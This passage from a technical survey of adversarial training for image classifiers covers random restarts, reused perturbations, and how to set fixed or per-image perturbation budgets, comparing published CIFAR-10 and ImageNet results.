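The first few restarts usually cause most of the drop in accuracy that restarts can produce. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 points. But a very large number of restarts can still matter. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 57.2% under a longer attack of 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator lowered it to 52.9% by adding 1,000 restarts. That test used only 1,000 images, so sampling error of a point or two could account for part of the drop.

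Restarts help much less when the gradients are misleading. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) attacked four published defences using 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Robust accuracy fell for three of the four compared with a single 40-step attack, but it remained far above the level found with the paper's own attack. The paper's explanation is that misleading gradients can cover so much of the permitted region that few random starts escape them.

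A brief search found no experiment that trains a model with several restarts per image and reports the gain. *ME-Net* (2019), which describes a defence that randomly masks pixels, briefly suggests using restarts during training to match the test conditions. Running a ten-step attack five times takes 50 passes through the network, so each weight update needs at least 51 passes, compared with 11 for a single run. The same computation would allow one 50-step attack. The gain from restarts in training is probably small, because the losses in the 100,000-start experiment clustered closely.

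### Reusing the previous epoch's perturbation

A random start discards the perturbations computed for an image in earlier epochs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that these remain largely useful because the network changes little from one epoch to the next. Perturbations computed for the networks of the three preceding epochs worked better against the current network than perturbations computed for separately trained copies. On CIFAR-10, taking one attack step per epoch and carrying the perturbation forward over ten epochs produced as high a loss as 12 steps from scratch.

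Their method, ATTA, stores a perturbed copy of every training image. In each epoch it does the following:

1. Apply the same random crop and flip to the clean image and its stored copy.
2. Run K attack steps from the stored copy, keeping the result within the budget around the clean image.
3. Update the weights on the result.
4. Undo the crop and flip, and store the new perturbation for the next epoch.

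On CIFAR-10, ATTA replaces its stored perturbations with small random ones every ten epochs. The network changes quickly early in training, and the reset removes perturbations that suited a much earlier version of it.

Undoing the crop and flip matters because each perturbation is computed for particular pixel positions. The usual CIFAR-10 procedure adds four pixels to each side of a 32 × 32 image, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and flips it half the time. With 81 window positions, each image has 162 possible versions, so two successive epochs rarely use the same one. If the code added the old perturbation to the new version, a change computed for the left edge of an object might land on the background. ATTA avoids this by storing the perturbation on the padded image, in its original orientation.

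Zheng and colleagues tested the realignment separately, using one attack step per epoch. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 50.96% with realignment and 42.55% without it. Clean accuracy was higher without it (91.65% versus 85.71%), as one would expect if misaligned perturbations make a weak training attack. Removing the crops and flips altogether gave a robust accuracy of 41.64%.

ATTA also lets the attack move further from the clean image by accumulating steps across epochs. With a budget of 0.031, a single step of 0.015 from the clean image gets only about halfway to the limit. Ten epochs of such steps add up to 0.15, nearly five times the budget. The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-34-10, a wide residual network.

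| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 min |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 min |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 min |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 min |

One-step ATTA was 15 times faster than PGD-10, but the reused start accounts for only about a factor of five. ATTA was already 2.9 times faster when both attacks took ten steps, probably mostly because its training schedule was shorter. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for 40 epochs but ran the other methods with the settings their original authors recommended, which for TRADES meant 100 epochs.

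### Replaying each minibatch

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed, saves computation by using each backward pass to get both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image. The algorithm updates the weights with the first gradient and moves the perturbation by a step of size ε with the second, then clips the perturbation to the budget. It repeats this m times in a row on each minibatch and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates unchanged. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 passes through the data.

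While a minibatch repeats, its images keep the same crops and flips, so the perturbation stays aligned with them. The last perturbation then becomes the start for the next minibatch, which contains different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for it to suit the new images and suspected that the benefit came simply from not starting at zero. In their one-step experiment, starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, slightly less than starting from uniform noise.

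The search is also coarse. The perturbation is zero at the start of training and each step moves every channel by ε, so after clipping, each channel can only be −ε, 0 or +ε.

In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, free training with eight replays (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.82% for free training and 45.84% for PGD-7. With fewer replays, the robust accuracy of free training fell to 41.15% at m = 4 and 33.92% at m = 2.

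### Later comparisons with PGD training

Both methods matched or beat PGD training in their original papers. But when *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) trained all three on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, both did worse than PGD training. ATTA took one attack step per epoch.

| Method | AutoAttack, WRN-28-10 | Training time | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Training time |
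|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 51.27% | 8.49 h | 45.97% | 1.23 h |
| ATTA | 46.84% | 1.70 h | 42.51% | 0.30 h |
| Free | 41.19% | 2.31 h | 36.00% | 0.33 h |

On the larger network, ATTA trained five times as fast as PGD-10, but its robust accuracy was 4.4 points lower. ATTA probably lost its lead because the PGD baseline in the original comparison was weak. The stronger test does not explain the change, since ATTA also trailed PGD-10 by 4.0 points under a simple PGD-10 test. Wong and colleagues found much the same for free training. When they applied the same fast-training techniques to both methods, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 69 minutes and free training reached 46.18% in 21 minutes.

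Reusing starts therefore saves computation but makes the model less robust. ATTA balances the two better than free training does, but it has to store a perturbation for every training image, while free training stores only one minibatch's perturbation. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Huang and colleagues shrank the stored perturbations from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels, keeping about 2% of the values, so that they would fit in memory.

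### Work from 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) propose a one-step training method that draws a new uniform start for every batch instead of reusing earlier perturbations. It keeps a running estimate of how linear the loss is, which sets the range of step sizes for the next batch. They argue that collapse comes from training on perturbations with too little variety. One collapsed network was accurate against FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but much less accurate against smaller ones of 2/255. Their argument is a reason for caution about stored starts, which vary less from epoch to epoch than random ones, although the SORA experiments vary the step size as well as the start.

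The clearest 2026 result for learned starts concerns attacks on finished models rather than adversarial training. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose an initial perturbation for attacks on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. One attack succeeded 63.4% of the time with 50 steps from the learned start, compared with 61.6% with 300 steps from a random start. A similar reduction in steps would be harder in adversarial training, because the model changes with every weight update and the proposed starts would have to change with it.

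*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) also uses restarts as a testing tool. It applies adversarial training to software agents that navigate around one another, and repeats its main test with five random starts per episode, taking the lowest success rate. The repeat checks the ranking of the methods, while the main results come from a single start.

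## How large a perturbation should the model be trained on?

The standard recipe trains and tests with the same perturbation budget, 8/255, but training with a slightly larger one, such as 9.6/255, can be worthwhile. A model that withstands every perturbation within 9.6/255 also withstands every perturbation within 8/255. The extra margin helps because networks are usually less robust on new images than on the images they trained on, and because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. But a larger budget makes the task harder and tends to lower clean accuracy.

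### Training slightly above the test budget

Gowal and colleagues multiplied the training budget by 1.1 and 1.2 and kept the test budget at 8/255. They used the same WRN-28-10 network and test attacks as in their step-count experiment.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
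| PGD-AT | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| PGD-AT | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% | 86.86% | 59.21% |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the larger budgets raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT by 0.85 and 1.01 points. Both gains are about four times the spread of ±0.23 between runs of the baseline. As in the step-count experiment, only the non-baseline figures come from the better of two runs. If ±0.23 is a standard deviation, picking the better run would typically add only about 0.13 points, so the gains are probably real. Clean accuracy was lower at both larger budgets, but it varies too much between runs to tell how large the drop is.

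With the extra images, PGD-AT gained only 0.31 and 0.36 points of robust accuracy, not much more than the spread of ±0.25. Its clean accuracy fell by 0.77 and 1.54 points, well outside the noise. A larger training budget therefore seems to do more harm than good when plenty of data is available. This may be because extra data narrows the gap between training and test robustness, so the slack has less effect.

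TRADES gained 0.89 and 0.59 points without extra images, but lost 0.24 and 0.81 with them. Gowal and colleagues write in their main text that TRADES did not improve as PGD-AT did, and suggest that its penalty already controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Results in their appendix contradict the first claim for models trained on CIFAR-10 alone, where TRADES gained as much as PGD-AT at 8.8/255. They report no spread for TRADES, so the smaller differences may be noise.

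These gains are modest, but so are the differences between training methods. PGD-AT at 9.6/255 came within 0.10 points of TRADES at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 alone, and its clean accuracy was 0.86 points higher. If a paper trains a new method on larger perturbations without reporting it, the method could get credit for a gain that PGD-AT would have made with the same change.

### Training at twice the test budget

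Much larger budgets cause problems even on the training images. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports training curves for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Each run lasted 100 epochs and used ten attack steps of ε/4. The steps could cover 2.5ε in total at every budget, so steps too small to use the full budget can't explain the results.

The error on attacked training images rose sharply with each small increase in the perturbation budget. At 16/255, even the error on clean training images hardly reached zero, although ordinary training fits the same images completely. The problem at this budget is therefore both a failure to fit the training data and a failure to generalize from it.

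The paper's explanation is a shortage of model capacity. Adversarial training trains the network to give one answer throughout the region around each image, and the volume of that region grows exponentially with the number of pixel channels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channels, so doubling ε multiplies the volume by 2 to the power of 3,072. Volume is a loose guide to difficulty, though, because even a simple function can be constant over a huge region. The task gets hard where regions with different labels come close together. The capacity explanation also only partly fits the paper's experiment with larger networks at 8/255, where many more weights reduced the error on attacked training images by only a small factor.

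*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) measured how training at 16/255 affects test accuracy. It compared PGD-AT and TRADES with AWP and FAT. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), used here on top of TRADES, also shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss before each update. FAT (friendly adversarial training) ends the attack soon after it fools the model. The table's test at 16/255 uses GAMA-PGD, a strong 100-step gradient attack.

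| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
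| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |

All four methods lost clean accuracy and became less robust at 8/255. PGD-AT lost 16 points of clean accuracy but gained 11 points of robust accuracy at 16/255. TRADES and AWP became less robust even at 16/255, the budget they had trained on. The paper does not explain why. Both methods use an attack that maximizes divergence from the clean prediction. Addepalli and colleagues elsewhere describe this attack as weaker than one that maximizes cross-entropy, and that weakness may matter more over a larger region.

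### Images whose class changes within the budget

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the labels. In one of their examples, an attack within 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog", so the network must learn to ignore features that would identify a real deer. In their judgement, attacks on CIFAR-10 don't change what a person sees at 8/255 but often do at 32/255. At 16/255, they change the apparent class of some images but not others.

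They use a simple model to explain why attacks on robust networks tend to produce such images. Let the label y be +1 or −1. One feature equals y with high probability, such as 0.9. Many other features each follow a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small, so each is only weakly related to the label. An ordinary classifier adds up the weak features because together they are very informative. An attack can fool it by shifting each weak feature by 2μ, which reverses their means. A shift of that size barely changes the strong feature, so a person who relies on the strong feature still sees the same class. A robust classifier has also learned to rely on the strong feature, so an attack has to change that feature to fool it. The better adversarial training works, the more likely its attack is to change an image's true class when the budget allows it.

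Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), handles class-changing images separately. ("Oracle" means the label a person would give.) The budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255 during training. Up to 12/255, the method assumes that no image changes class and uses a loss much like that of TRADES. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training iteration:

- **Class may change.** PGD finds a perturbation δ̂ within a reference budget of at least 16/255, and clipping it to the current budget gives δ̃. The network's prediction on the image with δ̃ should match a mixture of two other predictions, one for the clean image and one for the image with δ̂:

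$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\tilde\delta),\; w f_\theta(x) + (1-w) f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)\big)$$

- **Class should stay the same.** The attack maximizes cross-entropy minus a multiple of LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, based on a network's internal responses to them. This favours perturbations that fool the model without visibly altering the object. The prediction should then match the one for the clean image.

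With a weight w below 1, the network can predict partly "deer" for the frog that looks partly like a deer. No person labels the altered images, so training relies on the network's own prediction instead of human judgement, which could reinforce the network's mistakes. To compute LPIPS, Addepalli and colleagues use a running average of the network being trained, because the standard network for this measure couldn't separate images whose class had changed from the rest.

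The OA-AT paper compares its method with AWP after tuning the baselines over several training budgets. At 16/255, it treats a combined test with Square and RayS as more reliable, because these two attacks use no gradients and so rarely change an image's true class.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
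| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| WRN-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| WRN-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

OA-AT was more robust at both budgets with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and its training took about as long as AWP's. A model can therefore benefit from a training budget twice the test budget. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with w = 1 and no LPIPS term, which removes the treatment of class-changing images and keeps everything else. Comparing this model with full OA-AT measures how much of the benefit comes from that treatment.

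| ResNet-18 training | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% |
| OA-AT without the special treatment | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

Most of the improvement over plain AWP at 16/255 was present without the special treatment, so it must come from the rest of the recipe, which includes the growing budget, an attack on cross-entropy and larger weight perturbations. The special treatment raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and robustness at 8/255 by 0.9 points, but lowered robustness at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Some drop at 16/255 is expected, since GAMA-PGD counts it as an error when the model follows a real change of class.

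The budget at which an image changes class also varies between images. From looking at examples, Addepalli and colleagues suggest that it depends on contrast, with high-contrast objects staying recognizable at large budgets and faint ones changing class at smaller budgets. Consistent with this, OA-AT's lead over AWP was larger on high-contrast test images. If they are right, any single budget is too large for some images and too small for others, which is one argument for setting it separately for each image.

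### How narrowly one budget serves

An attacker may prefer a perturbation smaller than 8/255 because people are less likely to notice it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to spot altered images. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed stronger ones fairly often. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at small budgets deserves more attention, and they run AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 instead of at 8/255 alone.

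Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tried to train one network for the whole range. Their simplest alternative to a fixed budget draws a random one during training. Their main proposal, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), also takes the budget as an input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of a layer's output F(x):

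$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The layers' main weights are the same for every budget, and the additions increase the size of a ResNet-18 by 4.6%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over test budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 was 69.79% for PGD-AT at a fixed 8/255, 71.23% for PGD-AT with uniformly sampled budgets and 74.66% for TCN. Sampling mostly traded accuracy at large budgets for clean accuracy, which rose by 3.5 points while accuracy at 8/255 fell by 3.9. The best fixed budget, 4/255, averaged 70.62%, only 0.6 points below sampling.

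TCN's lead has two weaknesses. First, the network received the correct test budget as an input, which a defender would not normally know. With the input fixed at 8/255, its average fell to 73.14%, still the highest among methods that did not know the test budget. Second, and more seriously, all these averages come from PGD-20. Hou and Liu give AutoAttack results in an appendix, and the last column below averages them over the same five budgets.

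| ResNet-18 training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT at 1/255 | 93.09% | 83.65% | 71.31% | 41.12% | 7.12% | 59.26% |
| PGD-AT at 2/255 | 91.11% | 82.85% | 75.03% | 51.65% | 17.95% | 63.72% |
| PGD-AT at 4/255 | 88.51% | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% | 65.24% |
| PGD-AT at 8/255 | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% | 62.95% |
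| TCN | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% | 66.39% |

Hou and Liu's AutoAttack figures don't support their claim that TCN matches or beats the best fixed-budget model at every test budget under all their attacks. TCN was six points behind PGD-AT at 8/255. Its average was higher than that of training at 4/255, but almost entirely because of clean accuracy. Over the four nonzero budgets, the two are practically tied, at 59.5% and 59.4%. On a WRN-28-10, TCN averaged 66.8% under AutoAttack, below PGD-AT at both 8/255 (68.2%) and 4/255 (69.9%). On a ResNet-18, changing the test from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered TCN's accuracy at 8/255 by 20 points, compared with 12 for PGD-AT, which suggests some gradient masking. There are no AutoAttack results for uniformly sampled budgets, so the small advantage of sampling them is unconfirmed.

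The baselines were weak as well. With a ResNet-18, PGD-AT at 8/255 reached 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack in Hou and Liu's experiments but 48.58% in those of Addepalli and colleagues. One possible cause is that Hou and Liu used a twenty-fifth of the usual weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update to limit overfitting.

In the fixed-budget rows, a network trained at 1/255 kept only 7% accuracy at 8/255, while one trained at 8/255 lost nine points at both 0 and 1/255. Training with too small a budget hurt accuracy more than training with too large a one, and the middle budget of 4/255 was the best compromise on both networks. The tradeoff is different for text. Hou and Liu also trained news classifiers against word substitutions, and the largest training budget lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy with that budget averaged 51.3% over all test budgets,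 slightly above TCN's 50.8%.

Fixed budgets have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues took an agent that could already make a simulated two-legged robot run and trained it further while an attack distorted its observations. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well at that strength, but their robustness transferred poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained against uniformly sampled strengths coped with a wider range.

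A third group of agents trained against an attack whose strength varied from moment to moment, based on an estimate of how much reward the agent could still earn. The best setting was meant to preserve 60% of the difference between the reward without attack and the reward under the strongest attack. These agents beat the uniformly trained ones at every attack strength tested, including no attack. The evidence comes from a single task with three training runs per setting, and the attacks altered only what the agent observed, not how the robot moved.

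## Should each training example have its own perturbation budget?

Images lie at different distances, called margins, from the decision boundary. A budget of 8/255 is easy to meet for an image whose margin is already 20/255, but it may be impossible to meet for an image that closely resembles another class. Addepalli and colleagues saw images change class at 16/255 but not at 8/255. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that 8/255 is already too much for some images, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird with deer-like images close to it. A network that labels every image within 8/255 of that photograph "bird" will misclassify any deer among them that appears in the test set.

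*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on artificial data with two classes that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 found nearly the best line. With a budget of 4, no line could classify every point correctly under attack, so training gave up accuracy on some points and the boundary became much worse.

Their CIFAR-10 results are less clear-cut. They trained three VGG-16s, an older image network, with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (about 2.6, 5.1 and 7.7 out of 255) and tested each at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% each time, but on test images it fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the budget grew. The larger budgets lowered robust accuracy on new images, as the deer argument predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that images near the boundary were responsible.

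### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, worked out when adversarial training increases an image's margin. They use the logit-margin loss, which is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score:

$$L(\delta,\theta)=\max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)$$

This loss is negative when the model is right and zero on the boundary. Write r_θ(ρ) for the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to ρ. The margin is then

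$$d_\theta = r_\theta(0)=\min\{\|\delta\| : L(\delta,\theta)\ge 0\}$$

Let ρ* be the highest loss within the budget ε before a weight update, and suppose the update from θ₀ to θ₁ lowers that maximum. No perturbation within the budget now reaches ρ*, so the smallest one that does must be larger than before: r_θ₁(ρ*) > ε ≥ r_θ₀(ρ*). What this means for the margin depends on ε:

- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ* is at most zero. Reaching ρ* takes no more perturbation than reaching the boundary, so training has raised a lower bound on the margin.
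- If ε equals the margin, ρ* is zero and training has raised the margin itself.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ* is at least zero. Reaching ρ* takes at least as much perturbation as reaching the boundary, so training has raised only an upper bound.

A higher lower bound guarantees that the new margin exceeds ε, while a higher upper bound guarantees nothing. Even when the lower bound rises, the margin may have shrunk, for example from 12/255 to 10/255 with a budget of 8/255.

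To illustrate the difference in one dimension, suppose an attack can only push an input to the right, by a distance δ, and the loss is δ − 4, so the margin is 4. The table shows two possible weight updates.

| Loss function | Margin | Loss at δ = 2 | Loss at δ = 4 | Loss at δ = 8 | Distance at which the loss reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: δ − 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Update A: δ − 5 | 5 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
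| Update B: δ/2 − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With a budget of 8, both updates lower the worst loss from 4 to 3, so the training objective favors neither. Update A widens the margin to 5, while update B halves it to 2 and raises the upper bound even further. With a budget of 2 or 4, update B would increase the loss, so training would not make that update.

The theorem assumes that the attack finds the true maximum and that training uses the logit-margin loss. Ding and colleagues derive an approximate version of the lower-bound result for cross-entropy.

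### MMA: training at the boundary

The third column from the right suggests a remedy: lower the loss exactly at the boundary. In one dimension, L(d_θ, θ) = 0 for every θ, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial d_\theta}{\partial\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial L/\partial\theta}{\partial L/\partial\delta}$$

The loss rises with δ as the input crosses the boundary, so the denominator is positive and any update that lowers the loss there widens the margin. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training applies this to each correctly classified image until its margin reaches a cap, d_max. One iteration works as follows:

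1. Split the batch into images the model classifies correctly and images it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with the perturbation length stored from the previous epoch.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and adjust its length by bisection until the image sits on the boundary. The search tries longer perturbations if PGD failed and shorter ones if it succeeded.
4. Store the new length, and keep the perturbed image for training if that length is below d_max.
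5. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the misclassified clean images (weight 1), the correct clean images (weight ⅓) and the boundary images (weight ⅔).

In practice, the search is for the point where the correct class has a probability of one half. The true boundary can't be closer than that along the same line, because the model always predicts a class that has more than half the probability. Ding and colleagues added the clean images in step 5 because without them the loss surface became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

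The CIFAR-10 test counted a model as robust on an image only if the model withstood all 320 PGD runs, most of which were transferred from other models. The averages in the last column cover clean accuracy and accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 27.27% |
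| PGD-AT, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 28.28% |
| PGD-AT, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.95% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 26.87% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 28.86% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 29.39% |

MMA tolerates a badly chosen perturbation budget much better than PGD-AT does. PGD-AT at 24/255 learned almost nothing (random guessing gives 10% accuracy), but MMA with a cap of 32/255 still worked, because it perturbs an image only as far as the decision boundary when that distance is below the cap. At the usual test budget of 8/255, however, the best MMA model led PGD-AT by only 0.71 points.

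Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 training images, this time limiting the perturbation's Euclidean (ℓ2) length. By the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD-AT, compared with 20.4% with MMA. They conclude that PGD-AT "gives up" on hard images. But they trained PGD-AT with a budget of 2.5, about five times the usual 128/255, and their own theorem predicts that such a large budget will do badly.

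MMA's small advantage disappears under AutoAttack. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, trained one WRN-34-10 with MMA and another with PGD-AT. The MMA model's accuracy was one point higher under PGD-20 (57.12% versus 56.12%) but more than seven points lower under AutoAttack (44.52% versus 51.92%). One possible cause is that step 3 changes the length of PGD's perturbation but never its direction. If a shorter successful perturbation lies in another direction, the search overestimates the margin and training lowers the loss at the wrong point.

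### Instance-adaptive training

Balaji and colleagues had a different aim, which was to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness. Their method stores a budget for every image and adjusts it in small increments of γ:

1. For the first ten or so epochs, give every image the same budget. An untrained network guesses at random, so without this warm-up every attack would succeed and the budgets would collapse.
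2. After that, attack the image with its stored budget plus γ. If the model still classifies it correctly, choose this larger budget.
3. Otherwise, attack with the stored budget. If the model is correct, choose that one, and if not, choose the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget part of the way towards the chosen value. With a stored budget of 8, a chosen value of 10 and a smoothing constant of 0.1, for instance, the new budget is 8.2.
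5. Attack with the new budget and train on the result. If the model gets the clean image wrong, train on the clean image instead.

This takes up to three attacks per image in each iteration, so it can require nearly three times as much computation as PGD-AT. The table shows the main results. Every robustness test uses 1,000 attack steps. The CIFAR tests use a budget of 8/255. The ImageNet test uses 16/255, and its attack must make the model predict a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

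| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

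Adaptive budgets raised clean accuracy by four to twelve points. A smaller fixed budget would also raise it, so Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR models at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean against robust accuracy. The adaptive models had a better trade-off between the two than any of the fixed-budget models. The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet, where the adaptive ResNet-50 was more robust to attacks of 4/255 and 8/255 but lost 13 points of robust accuracy at 16/255.

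The images that ended up with small budgets often looked ambiguous to people, which supports the original argument. But this work predates AutoAttack, and MMA's reversal is a reason not to rely on PGD results for another method that trains close to the boundary. Without warm-up, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy was 38.08% instead of 41.16%, so some of the robustness comes from the epochs in which all images share one budget.

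### Customized budgets and softer labels

Customized adversarial training (CAT) needs only one attack per iteration. Every image starts with a budget of zero. Each iteration attacks the image with its current budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255). If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to 8/255; otherwise its budget stays the same. The weight update uses the attacked image in either case, so adjusting the budget requires no extra passes.

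The method also softens the label as the budget grows:

$$\tilde y_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here y_i puts all the probability on the correct class, u is a random set of class probabilities, and c is 10. At the full budget of 8/255, u gets about 31% of the label's weight. Cheng and colleagues reason that a good model should be unsure about an image near the boundary, so training it to be completely certain about such an image distorts the boundary.

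Cheng and colleagues report that a wide residual network reached a clean accuracy of 93.48% and a robust accuracy of 73.38% under PGD-20. Under the C&W attack, which uses the difference between class scores as its loss instead of cross-entropy, robust accuracy was only 61.88%. A gap of 11.5 points between two gradient attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking. In a second version, they added the C&W loss to the training loss, and accuracy under C&W rose to 71.67%, but this model was tested with a loss it had been trained against. Croce and Hein also found that attacks using the C&W loss can overstate robust accuracy by up to 21 points compared with attacks using their DLR loss.

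A robust accuracy above 70% is also hard to believe because Gowal and colleagues reached only 58.41% with a similar network and 500,000 extra images, in a much stronger test. Even if the gain were real, individual budgets alone could not explain it. When Cheng and colleagues tried the two parts of CAT separately on a VGG-16, neither adaptive budgets nor softened labels improved robust accuracy significantly.

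Growing the budget until an attack succeeds can also work with other limits on the attacker. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) limited how far an attack could move brightness across an image. During training, they increased this budget within a range and used the first adversarial example they found. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76%, compared with 3% for an undefended model. This comparison doesn't show that a varying budget is better than a fixed one.

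### Budgets based on vulnerability

Fakorede and colleagues set the budget by formula, with no search. Their first rule uses the model's probabilities on the clean image:

$$\varepsilon_i = \tfrac{8}{255}\,\exp\!\big(a\,(p_y - \max_{k\neq y}p_k)\big)$$

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, a is 0.58. An image that the model classifies correctly with full confidence gets a budget of 14.3/255, one it is undecided about gets 8/255, and one it confidently misclassifies gets 4.5/255.

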